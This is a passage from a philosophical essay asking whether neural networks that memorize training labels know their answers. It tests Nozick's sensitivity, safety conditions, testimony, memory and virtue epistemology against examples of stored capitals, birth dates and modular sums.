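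A low score doesn't show that an answer is independent of the fact either. Suppose a training set contains a thousand pages that say Canberra is the capital. Removing any one of them wouldn't change the answer, so each page has a score near zero. But if Dalgety had been the capital, all thousand pages would presumably have said so, and the network would have answered "Dalgety". So the facts people write about most often may have the lowest scores, even when the network has stored them and would have answered differently if they had been different.

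### When storing the exception beats the rule

A network that has memorized a list of capitals can track the facts better than one that has learned a rule. A network that always names a country's largest city wrongly answers "Sydney" for Australia, while one that has stored the exception answers "Canberra". If the almanac had said "Dalgety" because Dalgety was the capital, the memorizing network would have answered "Dalgety", and the rule-following network would still have answered "Sydney".

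The memorizing network also does better on some questions that both networks answer correctly. The French National Assembly sat at Versailles for most of the 1870s. If the government had stayed there, Paris would almost certainly still have been the largest city in France, so the rule-following network would still have answered "Paris". Its true answer is therefore not sensitive to the fact. A network that learned "Paris" from an almanac would have learned "Versailles" instead. Nozick would count only the memorizing network as knowing the capital of France, provided that it has beliefs at all.

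The rule fails here because the size of a city is not what makes it a capital. If the question were which French city has the most inhabitants, and the input listed the current populations, the rule would depend on exactly what makes the answer true. If Lyon had overtaken Paris last year, the input would be different, and the network would answer "Lyon" with the same weights. A network that had memorized the answer for the old figures would have nothing stored for the new ones. So a network with frozen weights can give sensitive answers about recent events if the input contains the fact and the network uses it.

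### Sums that could not have been different

The third condition is of no use for arithmetic, since no sum could have been different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nozick himself admitted this limit. (Safety, which asks whether one could easily have been wrong, can avoid the problem by considering answers to other questions.)

In the standard logic of such conditionals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a conditional with an impossible first half is automatically true, so anyone who believes a true sum meets the third condition, however they came to believe it. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* gives the example of a boy who believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because his grandmother says so, when she is only guessing. He meets the condition even though he doesn't know the sum. The fourth condition doesn't help, because in the same logic any conditional whose two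 halves are both true is true.

Nozick wanted his fourth condition to require more than this, and suggests that the person must also have the belief in other close situations where $p$ is true. Understood this way, the condition does distinguish the two networks. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the pairs, so a different random choice might easily have left out 100 and 50. Over many such choices, a purely memorizing network would answer 37 about 31% of the time, because it would store the answer in 30% of cases and guess it in 1 of 113 of the rest. A network that had learned to add would answer 37 nearly every time. For sums, then, a high memorization score is evidence that an answer fails the fourth condition, since it shows that the network would not have given the answer without that training pair.

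This result again depends on what we include in the method. Baumann describes a bank robber, Gottit, who wears a perfect mask of his rival's face. By chance the mask slips and a passer-by recognizes him. The passer-by would have named the rival if the mask hadn't slipped, but obviously still knows that the robber is Gottit. Luck in finding the evidence doesn't prevent knowledge. A defender of the memorizing network can say that its method was to be trained on this particular pair, and that with this method it would always have answered 37. If the method couldn't include the particular evidence used, nobody could know a birth date from a page they happened to open.

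*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* replaces the logic instead. In relevance logic, a conditional is true only if its first half has some bearing on its second, so not everything follows from an impossible first half. On this account, Bobby knows that 7 + 4 = 11 if he learned it from a teacher who wouldn't have said so if it weren't true, but he doesn't know a sum he got from someone who was guessing. By the same reasoning, we could say that a network knows its answers if its labels came from a working calculator, but not if they were drawn at random. This fits our judgements well, but it relies on the claim that the calculator would have shown something else if the sum had been different. It is hard to see how anyone could check that, apart from checking that the calculator gets other sums right.

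### Knowing the capital without knowing that the almanac is right

The best-known objection to sensitivity concerns a principle called closure. If you know $p$, and you know that $p$ implies $q$, then you also know $q$, at least once you have drawn the conclusion. This is how we extend our knowledge by reasoning, and the principle looks hard to deny.

Sensitivity conflicts with the principle that if you know one thing, and know that it implies another, you also know the other. Nozick, writing in Jerusalem, knew that he was sitting there. If he hadn't been, he would have been standing up, asleep, or in a nearby town, and wouldn't have believed that he was sitting in Jerusalem. His sitting there implies that he was not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain. But if he had been in the tank, he would still have believed that he wasn't. That belief is not sensitive,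 so on Nozick's account he knew where he was but not that he was outside the tank.

A more ordinary example gives the same result as the Alpha Centauri case. A pupil learns from a careful almanac that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If Canberra is the capital, it follows that the almanac didn't print "Canberra" by mistake. The pupil's belief about the capital is sensitive, because if the capital were Dalgety, the almanac would have printed "Dalgety" and she would have believed it. But if the almanac had printed "Canberra" by mistake, she would still have believed that it hadn't. So she knows the capital but doesn't know that the almanac is right about it.

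Nozick accepted this and gave up closure. So did Dretske, who defends the decision at length in *The Case against Closure* (2014). He argues that you can see that an animal at the zoo is a zebra, but looking at it gives you no evidence that it isn't a cleverly painted mule, because the mule would look the same. If knowing that it was a zebra required knowing that it wasn't a painted mule, you would know very little about the world. He adds that other attitudes don't obey a similar principle. Someone can regret drinking three martinis without regretting that he drank something.

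Dretske keeps closure for modest conclusions, so if you see that there are cookies in a jar, you also know that the jar isn't empty. He admits that it sounds absurd to say "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat". He compares this to saying that a refrigerator is empty but has lots of things in it, which also sounds absurd but can be true, because the refrigerator is full of gas molecules we normally don't count.

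John Hawthorne, his opponent in the debate, argues that if we give up closure, we also have to give up the principle that someone who knows "$p$ and $q$" can know $q$ by inferring it. The almanac shows the problem for Nozick. Take the statement "Canberra is the capital, and the almanac has not printed it by mistake". The closest situation in which this is false is the one where Dalgety is the capital, and the pupil wouldn't believe the statement there. On Nozick's account, she therefore knows the whole statement but not its second half. This is much harder to accept than Dretske's painted mule, and the comparison with the refrigerator doesn't make it easier.

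Several tracking theorists, including Adams, Clarke and Black, argue that sensitivity and closure are compatible once we pay proper attention to methods, as Zhao reports. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* offers a detailed version in which sensitivity applies to a person's reasons. A boy called Jimmy sees a zebra at a zoo with no lookalikes nearby, so he knows that it is a zebra. He then infers that it isn't a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which he couldn't tell apart from a zebra. His reason for this conclusion is the fact that the animal is a zebra. That fact would not hold if the animal were a zonkey, so the reason is sensitive and Jimmy knows the conclusion.

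In the same way, the pupil could infer from the fact that Canberra is the capital that her almanac has not misprinted it, and so know this without checking a second book. That seems too easy. The paper's answer is that Jimmy lacks a further kind of knowledge, which it calls contrastive, because his experience would have been the same if the animal had been a zonkey. The pupil lacks it too, because the page would have looked the same to her if "Canberra" had been a misprint.

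## Could the network easily have been wrong?

If "Canberra" had been a misprint, the pupil with the careful almanac would still have believed that it was not one. But careful almanacs hardly ever misprint a capital, so she could not easily have been wrong about this. Several philosophers, most prominently Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, have argued that knowledge requires safety rather than sensitivity. Roughly, a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed something false by the same method. If the pupil's beliefs about the capital and about the misprint are both safe, she can know both, and we don't have to give up closure.

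### Three versions of the condition

All three philosophers look at close possibilities, which are ways things could easily have gone. Sosa's version, from 1999, turns Nozick's third condition round. With the method $M$ included, as Baumann writes it, the condition is

$$B_M(p) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; p$$

The condition is that if the person believed $p$ by method $M$, $p$ would be true. Under the standard logic of conditionals, every true belief would meet this condition automatically, so Sosa requires $p$ to be true in every close possibility where the person believes it by that method.

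Pritchard starts from an account of luck. Someone is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses by a metre and luckier if it misses by a centimetre, because less would have had to change for it to hit. He therefore separates very close possibilities from those a little further off. A belief is safe if, among the possibilities where the person forms it in the same way, it is true in all the very close ones and most of those a little further off.

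Williamson allows no errors in close cases, and he also counts false beliefs in similar propositions as errors. On his view, someone knows $p$ on some basis only if, in every close case, any similar proposition they believe on a similar basis is true. Suppose you correctly judge by eye that a tree is 600 inches tall. Your eyes can't distinguish it from a 601-inch tree, so you could easily have judged the taller tree to be 600 inches tall too. Williamson concludes that you don't know the tree's height to the nearest inch.

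| Version | Errors that count | Close errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sosa | false belief in the same proposition, by the same method | none |
| Pritchard | the same, extended to other propositions when $p$ is a necessary truth | none very close, a few further off |
| Williamson | also false beliefs in similar propositions, by similar methods | none |

Forming no belief does not count as an error under any version of the safety condition. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even though she could easily have been watching a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car.

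The differences matter when labels come from a random source. Suppose someone drew "Canberra" from a hat of ten city names and a network stored it as the capital of Australia. Canberra is the capital in every close possibility, so the network is right in all those where it answers "Canberra", and its answer passes Sosa's test. In nine draws out of ten, the network would have stored another city and answered the question falsely. Sosa's version doesn't count those errors, because the network would have been endorsing a different proposition. Williamson's version does count them, and so does Pritchard's if we extend it beyond necessary truths. Sosa's version is therefore too weak to explain what is wrong with random labels.

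### Why safety is not sensitivity

As conditionals about what would have happened, "if she believes it, it is true" and "if it is false, she doesn't believe it" are different claims, although they look equivalent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from David Lewis in which Boris stayed away from a party only because Olga was there, while Olga would have gone regardless of Boris. In this case, "if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true, but "if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone" is false.

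To test sensitivity, we look at the closest situation in which the fact is false, however far away that is, whereas to test safety we look only at close situations. The pupil's belief that there is no misprint is therefore safe but not sensitive.

A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Mary reads her temperature from an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show it correctly as 38°C. Her belief is sensitive because, in the closest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. But in other close situations she reads the thermometer and gets her temperature wrong, so her belief isn't safe.

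### A coin toss and a hat full of sentences

Neither sensitivity nor Sosa's version of safety helps us judge whether someone knows the answer to a sum, because nobody can falsely believe a necessary truth. Pritchard and Williamson avoid the problem by looking at what else the method could have led the person to believe.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, with no idea which is true. The toss leads them to believe the first, which could not have been false. But it could just as easily have led them to believe the second, which is false, so they don't know that 42 × 17 = 714. In another example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card leads Pat to believe that oranges are fruits, and the second that America is a province of Australia. On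 Williamson's version, the false belief from the second card shows that Pat didn't know that oranges are fruits.

This doesn't rule out every bad method. In a footnote, Baumann describes Jack, who wants to settle whether every figure with three angles has three sides. He decides that any number on a die will mean yes, then throws it. If Jack uses the die only for this question, his method can't produce a false belief, yet he obviously doesn't know the answer.

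A network that gives 37 as the sum of every pair of numbers modulo 113 will always be right about 100 and 50. But it is wrong on 12,656 of the 12,769 pairs in the full table. Whether its answer for 100 and 50 is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong, depends on whether its answers for other pairs count.

### Three stored lists

The same choice arises for networks that store answers in a more sensible way. Consider three of them, each of which correctly answers the question we ask it:

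- The first has stored 10,000 birth dates, including Ada Lovelace's, from a carelessly copied list in which 5% of the entries are wrong.
- The second has stored the same 10,000 dates from a checked source, without an error.
- The third has stored 3,830 correct sums modulo 113 and guesses at the 8,939 pairs it has not seen.

Suppose also that users ask the first two networks about 20,000 people, half of whom are not on the list, and that guesses at a birth date never succeed. The number of wrong answers then depends on how we describe the method:

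| Stored list | "Consult this entry" | "Consult the list" | "Answer questions of this kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates, 5% wrong | none | 500 of 10,000 | 10,500 of 20,000 |
| dates, checked | none | none | 10,000 of 20,000 |
| sums | none | none | about 8,860 of 12,769 |

If the method is "consult this entry", all three answers are safe. If it is "consult the list", the first network fails Williamson's test, because 500 of its 10,000 lookups give wrong answers. Pritchard might still count it as safe, since 95% of the lookups are right and that is "most", but only if none of the wrong entries is very close. They do seem very close, since someone who asked about Lovelace could presumably have asked about the next person just as easily.

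If we describe the method as "answer questions of this kind", none of the three networks knows anything. This is absurd for birth dates, because a person who learned 10,000 dates from a reliable register would know them, however many other people the register left out. The result is more plausible for sums, because a better method was available.

Part of the trouble in the last column arises because the networks always give an answer. A person asked about someone who isn't in the register says "I don't know", and forming no belief doesn't make their other beliefs unsafe. If we programmed the second network to leave a blank for people outside its list, its 10,000 errors would disappear and its answer about Lovelace would be safe on even the broadest description, although the network would still store that answer in the same way.

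Any belief comes from a method that we can describe more or less broadly, and the description can decide whether the belief counts as reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Williamson accepts that his account faces it. He describes methods very narrowly, so seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are different bases for believing that one has seen a dog. A dachshund's owner can therefore know that she has seen a dog even if she might have mistaken a wolf for one.

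However, descriptions of a method can be too narrow. Mortini (2022), in *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation*, considers a driver called Barney who sees the only real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Most philosophers say that Barney doesn't know it is a barn. But if we describe his method as "seeing a real barn", it can never give him a false belief. Similarly, "consulting a correct entry" never gives a wrong answer, so this description would make every true stored answer safe, including one drawn from a hat.

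### Could a circuit settle the method?

To identify the method a person used, we rely mostly on ordinary descriptions of what they did. With a network, researchers can look for the circuit that produced the answer, so a natural proposal is that two answers come from the same method when the same circuit produces them.

This works well for the adding network. One circuit handles all 12,769 pairs, so an error on any of them would count against its answer for 100 and 50, but it makes almost none. Its answer is therefore safe under a broad description of how it was produced, one we didn't choose to suit the result.

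The proposal works badly for memorized answers. If a network uses unrelated weights for each stored entry, each entry counts as its own method, and every correct entry counts as safe. The network would then have a safe belief about a photograph of a frog even if the photograph had been labeled "frog" by chance. The less the stored entries had in common, the less errors in some would count against the others, which is surely backwards.

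A defender could reply that the entries still share a training algorithm and the list it ran on. When we ask whether a pupil knows a date from a book, we care whether the book is reliable, not which brain cells hold the date. That seems right, so the circuit alone no longer settles how broadly to describe the method. A shared circuit is a good reason to describe it broadly, but unconnected entries may all come from the same unreliable source, so the lack of a shared circuit is not a good reason to describe it narrowly.

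### Another seed, another sample, another copyist

A trained network's weights always give the same answer to the same question, but this does not rule out that the network could easily have been wrong. Williamson makes a similar point about determinism with the example of a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Even if the laws of nature determine everything that happens, the ball is not safe from falling, because its initial conditions could easily have been slightly different. Training also has initial conditions, the random starting weights, which the programmer can set by choosing a number called a seed.

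Changing only the seed should make little difference to memorized answers. Another copy of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 network that also fitted every training label would give the same answers to the training photographs, including any wrong ones. Answers to held-out photographs could change more, since two copies that each get 85.75% of them right could disagree on anywhere from none to 28.5%. By this test alone, a memorized answer can be safer than one the network works out.

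Changing the sample matters more. Feldman and Zhang found high memorization scores for many ImageNet photographs, so if the sample could easily have been different, the network's answers for those photographs could easily have been different too. But most of those answers would have changed because the network lacked the evidence, and luck in finding evidence doesn't prevent knowledge.

A different copyist is the hardest variation to dismiss. Suppose the copyist of the careless list gets 5% of entries wrong. Lovelace's date is right, but if the same person copied it again, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of an error. Suppose the same person also copied the checked list, but two proofreaders then each caught 99% of the remaining errors. The chance of an error in a given entry is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 200,000.

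The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to count such changes as close, even though they happened before the network answered. Sally sees red shoes under red lights, but she doesn't know that they are red if the shop could easily have put out white ones, which would also have looked red. If close possibilities had to share the actual world's whole past, many beliefs about the past would be safe just by being true. Once we let the copying vary, even the method "consult this entry" can produce a wrong answer. So on Williamson's version, the first network doesn't know Lovelace's birth date under any of the three descriptions.

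Pritchard and Williamson both reject the idea that an error is close when its probability is high enough. Pritchard points out that you can know you lost the lottery by reading the result in a newspaper, but not by thinking about the odds, even though newspapers misprint results more often than any given ticket wins. In his view, only a few balls have to fall differently for you to win, whereas a lot has to go wrong at a newspaper for it to misprint the result. Critics can reply that one technical glitch at the printer's is a smaller change than seven balls landing in the right slots.

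Williamson adds that small risks accumulate. With a risk of 1 in 200,000 per entry, a list of a million entries has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one error. Williamson still thinks that someone who safely believes each entry can safely believe the whole list on that basis. If a high chance of error always meant that an error could easily have happened, a person could know every entry without being able to know that they are all correct.

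3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* describes how philosophers disagree about what "close" means, having explained it in terms of danger, chance, similarity and normality. Hawthorne objects to using physical chance because the past is already fixed, so dogmatic beliefs about it would be safe almost automatically. A draw from a hat last year would be as fixed as an entry in an almanac. Normality handles these cases better, since a misprint in a checked almanac is abnormal and an unlucky draw is not. But it is less clear how normality applies to a copyist who normally makes mistakes in 5% of entries.

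### Robbers and clocks

Baumann argues that knowledge doesn't require safety. In the full story of the robber Gottit, his rival Nogood robs banks in a perfect Gottit mask. Frank, the passer-by, sees Gottit's own mask slip and correctly believes that the robber is Gottit. But Frank could easily have seen Nogood in disguise and falsely believed the same thing. So his belief looks unsafe, even though he surely knows that the robber is Gottit.

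The obvious reply is that seeing a mask slip is a different method from looking at a face. Baumann answers that the two faces would look the same to Frank. If the method includes the fact that the face really is Gottit's, it excludes false beliefs by definition. Baumann also describes a variation in which many robbers wear Gottit masks and Gottit has forgotten his. In that case Frank doesn't know, because he could easily have seen one of the other robbers. Baumann sees no reason why those robbers should be a close possibility in one story but not in the other.

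But Frank can see a mask slip, so we can distinguish the methods without mentioning whose face is underneath. Baumann allows us to suppose that nobody in town wears one mask over another. Trusting the face under a slipped mask would then never mislead Frank, whereas trusting an ordinary face often would. This answers the example, but only by choosing the description of the method that gives the right result.

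Christoph Kelp's example is harder to answer in this way. A demon wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 and will tamper with the clock if he comes downstairs at any other time. Russell happens to come down at 8:22, so the demon does nothing and Russell reads a working clock. He seems to know the time, although he would have been wrong if he had come down a minute earlier. Kelp argues that a condition weak enough to allow this as knowledge will also imply that Barney knows he is looking at a barn.

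Mortini answers that we should hold the environment fixed as well as the method. The fake barns are really there, whereas the demon never touched the clock. If a training script picks at random from ten files and happens to get the only accurate one, the network's correct answers are like Barney's belief. If there is only one file, and a saboteur would have corrupted it had training started a day later, they are like Russell's. Mortini concedes that if we describe the environment so precisely that it includes Barney's exact position in front of the real barn, his belief becomes safe again. The generality problem therefore arises for environments too.

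Baumann's deeper objection is that there may be no non-arbitrary way to rank possibilities by closeness. Two people can disagree about which possibilities are close without either being mistaken, but he thinks they can't both be right about whether Frank knows. This would not trouble Williamson, because he never offered closeness as an independent test. According to 3:16 AM, he told Goldman that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can decide whether their belief is safe. This is a fair defence of safety as a description of how knowledge is structured, but it helps much less with networks, where we are trying to find out whether they know.

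### Do we want our beliefs to be safe?

Piller (2019) argues in *Beware of Safety* that safety gets the relation between belief and world backwards. We want our beliefs to fit the world, just as we want shoes that fit our feet rather than feet that fit our shoes. Suppose you look at your watch and realize that it is ten to nine and you will be late for your nine o'clock wedding. You want to know the time, but you don't want your belief to be true, let alone to stay true in every close possibility.

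Sosa has a reasonable answer, which Piller quotes but doesn't accept. We can want to believe a claim only if it is true, without wanting the claim to be true. The bridegroom who is running late can want his watch to be reliable and still hope that the time is earlier than the watch shows.

Piller's second argument is more damaging, at least to Sosa's version. In it, a man recognizes insults only when people shout obscenities at him. Whenever he believes that someone has insulted him, he is right, so those beliefs are safe. But he misses all the subtle insults and wrongly believes the remarks were harmless. Piller concludes that we should ask whether the person is safe from error, not whether a particular belief is, and that people are safe from error when they can tell the relevant things apart. Our skill at mathematics, rather than the necessity of its truths, protects us from mathematical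 error.

Williamson can agree with much of this, since his version also counts mistakes about similar propositions. Piller's proposal makes held-out questions very important for sums, though not for birth dates. Held-out sums test whether the network can tell right answers from wrong ones beyond its stored list.

### The right explanation instead

Some philosophers explain knowledge without appealing to close possibilities. On the view Mortini calls explanationism, you know something when you believe it on the basis of the right explanation, which usually means that its truth helps explain why you believe it. In a case of Pritchard's, Temp checks the temperature of a room on a broken thermometer, but a hidden helper always adjusts the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs could not easily be false, but explanationism implies that he doesn't know the temperature, because the temperature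 doesn't explain the reading. A network that named Australia's capital would be in a similar position if the government moved the capital to whatever city the network named.

One fact can also explain something that another doesn't, even if both are true in exactly the same possible situations. If Dr Jekyll is Mr Hyde, your friend lives next to both or neither, but only "because Mr Hyde lives next door" explains why your friend is in danger. This lets the view apply to sums. A broken calculator that shows random numbers may happen to show 156 for 12 × 13, but it doesn't show 156 because that is the product. A working calculator does, and perhaps a network that stored its answers from one does too.

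On this view, a correct entry in any of the three lists can count as knowledge if its source recorded it because it was true. The 500 wrong dates don't prevent Lovelace's from counting if the copyist read her line in the register and copied it accurately. We no longer have to choose between one entry and the whole list.

But explanationism may count too many beliefs as knowledge. A real barn explains why Barney believes he sees one, so on a simple version of the view he knows. Mortini ultimately defends safety and rejects explanationism. A worse version of the careless list raises the same doubt. If 9,999 of its 10,000 dates were wrong and the copyist had read only Lovelace's line properly, the right explanation would still connect her birthday to the network's answer, but anyone relying on that network would be very lucky to have asked about her.

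## Does anyone who learned an answer by rote know it?

A pupil who learns a date from a good textbook isn't just lucky to get it right, unlike a network that stored its one correct date from a list full of errors. Suppose she reads that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 and repeats the date until she remembers it. A year later she writes it down in a test, though she has forgotten which book it came from and couldn't work out the date from anything else she knows. Hardly anyone would deny that she knows when the battle took place.

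The pupil who learned a date by rote is the strongest case for the memorizing network. If the pupil knows the date, then someone can know an answer without having a rule for it. Anyone who denies that a network knows a date it stored from an equally good source has to find something that the pupil has and the network lacks.

### What the source has to be like

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what other people tell us, in speech or in writing. According to *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018), most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, and they argue mainly about how and when we can learn from it.

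On one view, a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a counterexample from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a creationist teacher, has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She teaches it anyway, and her pupils believe her. Lackey argues that they can come to know it, although Stella doesn't. Sanford Goldberg has described similar cases in which the speaker's belief is unsafe but the hearer still gains knowledge.

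This matters for networks because the people who handle labels often don't know whether the labels are true. A clerk may type in an almanac's entries without paying attention to them, and a program that copies them has no beliefs. If Stella's pupils can know what she teaches them, such intermediaries don't prevent knowledge as long as they pass on the entries accurately. A network trained on a careful almanac therefore meets any reasonable requirement on the source, while one trained on names drawn from a hat does not.

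Some philosophers think that testimony works through a personal relationship. They say that when a friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, her assurance is part of what justifies your belief. Nobody gave the network an assurance, since people write almanacs for human readers. But suppose Evelyn overhears your friend and knows just as much about her as you do. It is hard to see why Evelyn's belief should be less justified than yours. A network trained on text meant for people is in Evelyn's position, so the lack of an assurance doesn't count for much against it.

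### What the learner has to be like

Philosophers disagree more about what the hearer must contribute. Reductionists require her to have positive reasons for thinking that the speaker is reliable, and these reasons can't rest on testimony. The pupil may have a few, if she has checked some of the book's other claims. A network trained only on a list of dates has none, because the list is its only contact with the world. But three-year-olds don't have enough experience to judge their parents' reliability either, and they still seem to learn a great deal from them.

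Non-reductionists ask for less, holding that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. A network would pass this test too easily, because a system with no reasons of any kind has no reasons for doubt. Critics say that people pass it too easily as well. In another of Lackey's examples, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It seems to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no reason to doubt the notebook, but it would be irrational to believe it. Lackey's own view is that the speaker must actually be reliable and the hearer must have enough reasons that relying on the speaker is not irrational.

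Lackey's example of Quinn is the most troubling for the claim that a memorizing network knows its answers. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have done so even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. Lackey concludes that Quinn doesn't know Kevin is moving. Goldberg and Henderson, who are non-reductionists, likewise require the hearer to be on the lookout for reasons to doubt.

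The CIFAR10 networks of Zhang and colleagues, which fitted random labels as completely as true ones, closely resemble Quinn. The pupil, by contrast, would have suspected a misprint if her book had dated the Battle of Hastings to 1966, because her grandparents remember that year and have never mentioned an invasion.

A network trained on many texts has some protection against errors in them. Suppose 999 pages give Canberra as the capital of Australia and one gives Sydney. The standard loss for language models is lowest on these pages when the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 99.9%, so the one bad page hardly affects its answer. But the network would treat 999 copies of the same misprint in the same way. And when a fact appears only once in the training data, there may be no correct copies to offset a mistake. Philosophers make several demands on someone who learns from testimony,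 and the hardest for a memorizing network to meet is that she would have noticed good reasons for doubt.

### Remembering the date a year later

The pupil also has to keep her knowledge until the test. One traditional theory holds that anyone who remembers that something is so must know it. This doesn't help us with networks, because we would have to establish that a network knows a date before we could say it remembers the date. The word "memorization" doesn't settle the matter either, because in machine learning it is a technical term.

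The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes three more useful problems. One, the problem of forgotten evidence, is to explain how the pupil's belief can still be justified when she no longer remembers the book. Reliabilists answer that a belief is justified if a reliable process formed it or keeps it in place. A network does very well by this standard, since its weights don't change after training and it will give the same date a year from now. By contrast, psychologists now think that human remembering, especially of events, normally generates new content rather than simply bringing back an unchanged record.

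Internalists, by contrast, hold that justification depends only on a person's mental life. The pupil *seems to remember* that the battle was in 1066, and this gives her a reason to believe it. If a network has no experience of seeming to remember, it has no such reason. But the pupil rarely thinks about Hastings, and we suppose that she knows the date even when she isn't thinking about it. This is the problem of stored beliefs. Some internalists solve it by saying that a disposition to recollect is enough. A network has at least a disposition to produce the date. Matthew Frise argues, more radically, that if believing requires a certain relation to a mental representation, people have no stored beliefs at all, because human memory doesn't work in the way that storing them would require. On that view, a pupil who isn't thinking about the date has no more of a belief about it than a network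 that nobody is using.

The third problem, forgotten defeat, concerns beliefs formed on poor grounds. Suppose the pupil got "1066" from a classmate who was guessing, and later forgot this. If seeming to remember the date is enough to justify believing it, she has gained a justification simply by forgetting where it came from. A network trained on labels drawn from a hat is in a similar position from the beginning, because the labels don't include a record of how they were chosen. Those who think forgetting can't improve a belief will want the history of a stored answer to count, even when the learner has no access to it. They can then treat answers from the almanac differently from answers drawn from a hat, for networks as well as for pupils.

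### Who deserves the credit?

Virtue accounts of knowledge require the knower to have reached the truth through an ability or virtue of her own. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) retells an example from Linda Zagzebski. A judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man because someone has fabricated the evidence. Then someone secretly swaps the man for the real killer, so the judge ends up sentencing the right person. The judge acted well, but that isn't why the outcome was right. In Zagzebski's view, a true belief reached this way isn't knowledge.

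A pupil who crams for a test may care only about her mark, but she still knows that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. Drawing on Zagzebski's view that intellectual virtues aim at the truth, Fierro and colleagues require that only truthfulness motivate a language model's belief. The pupil's case shows that this condition is too strict, at least in this form. A memorizing network doesn't meet it, since the training algorithm lowers the loss whether or not the labels are true.

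Ernest Sosa defines an intellectual virtue, without mentioning motives, as "a quality bound to help maximize one's surplus of truth over error". Whether the ability to store labels fits this definition depends on how many of the labels are correct. If CIFAR10's original labels are all correct, a network that stores them has 50,000 right answers and no wrong ones, while a network that stores random labels has about 5,000 right answers and 45,000 wrong ones. Human memory also keeps whatever we put into it, so a fair test of a person's or a network's memory would assume a reliable source.

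Even with a decent source, it isn't obvious how much credit the learner deserves. Suppose a traveller asks a passer-by for directions and is told that her hotel is three blocks down the road. The passer-by supplied nearly everything, yet the traveller seems to know where the hotel is. If virtue accounts require the success to come *mainly* from the knower's own ability, they exclude the traveller and the pupil along with the network. If they require only that the learner choose a sensible source and retain what it says, the network still falls short, because it can retain answers but can't choose their source. The network that learned to add modulo 113 has a much better claim to credit, at least for its held-out sums, because nobody gave it those answers.

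Virtue accounts suggest one useful experiment. A model might name the right city because that city is a common answer, regardless of which country the question is about. In work that Fierro and colleagues describe, researchers removed critical parts of a question and discarded any fact that the model could still predict. They treated those answers as guesses, and a virtue theorist would give the model no credit for them.

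Sosa also distinguishes animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable process, from reflective knowledge, which also needs a justification for trusting that process. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) grants that neural networks have a kind of animal knowledge, because they generalize from their data. But Hila argues that they can't access the reasons their answers are well founded or evaluate evidence for themselves. On this view, language models reliably transmit information that people have already justified, and they would pass on errors just as unreflectively.

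A lot of what the pupil knows fits this description too. Hila accepts that students get most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and classrooms, by trusting a long chain of other people. In Hila's view, this knowledge is justified by the work of a whole community, whose members apply the highest standards in their own field and keep checking whether their sources in other fields deserve trust. The pupil can play a small part in this, for instance by asking who wrote her book, while a network that only turns the names of battles into dates can't. But this is a difference in what the pupil could do, and she may never have done it. If knowing a date required checking the author first, most of us would know very few dates.

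### Knowing the date without understanding it

Another way to demand more than memory is to separate knowledge from understanding, as Jonathan Kvanvig, Alison Hills and Duncan Pritchard do. In Pritchard's example, a young child learns from a parent that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child can know this with no understanding of how faulty wiring could start a fire.

The pupil's classmate may be able to explain why the battle took place in 1066. Edward the Confessor died that January without a child, Harold took the throne, and William of Normandy invaded to claim it. If Edward had lived another ten years, the invasion would probably have come later or not at all. Only the classmate can work this out, but both of them know the date. A memorizing network could be in the same position as the pupil. Among those who ask for more than memory, this is the most favorable view of a memorizing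 network, because they call what it lacks something other than knowledge.

Hila is stricter about mathematics, holding that nobody can justify the claim that there are transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, without understanding the proof. Someone who accepts the claim because mathematicians do is depending on their reliability. But we can say that this person knows there are such numbers without understanding why. Similarly, someone who learns 3,830 sums modulo 113 from a correct table can know each of them, and her lack of understanding will show when she has to do a sum that isn't in the table. So a low held-out score is better evidence that a network doesn't understand addition than that it doesn't know the sums it has stored.

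### Does the network believe its answers?

The pupil believes that the battle was in 1066, but a network may have no beliefs. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) use the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. They say that believing something means taking it to be true, which is a mental state. They argue that machines have no mental states and therefore no beliefs or knowledge, so attributing either to them is a category mistake. They also point out that language models work by learning statistical associations between words.

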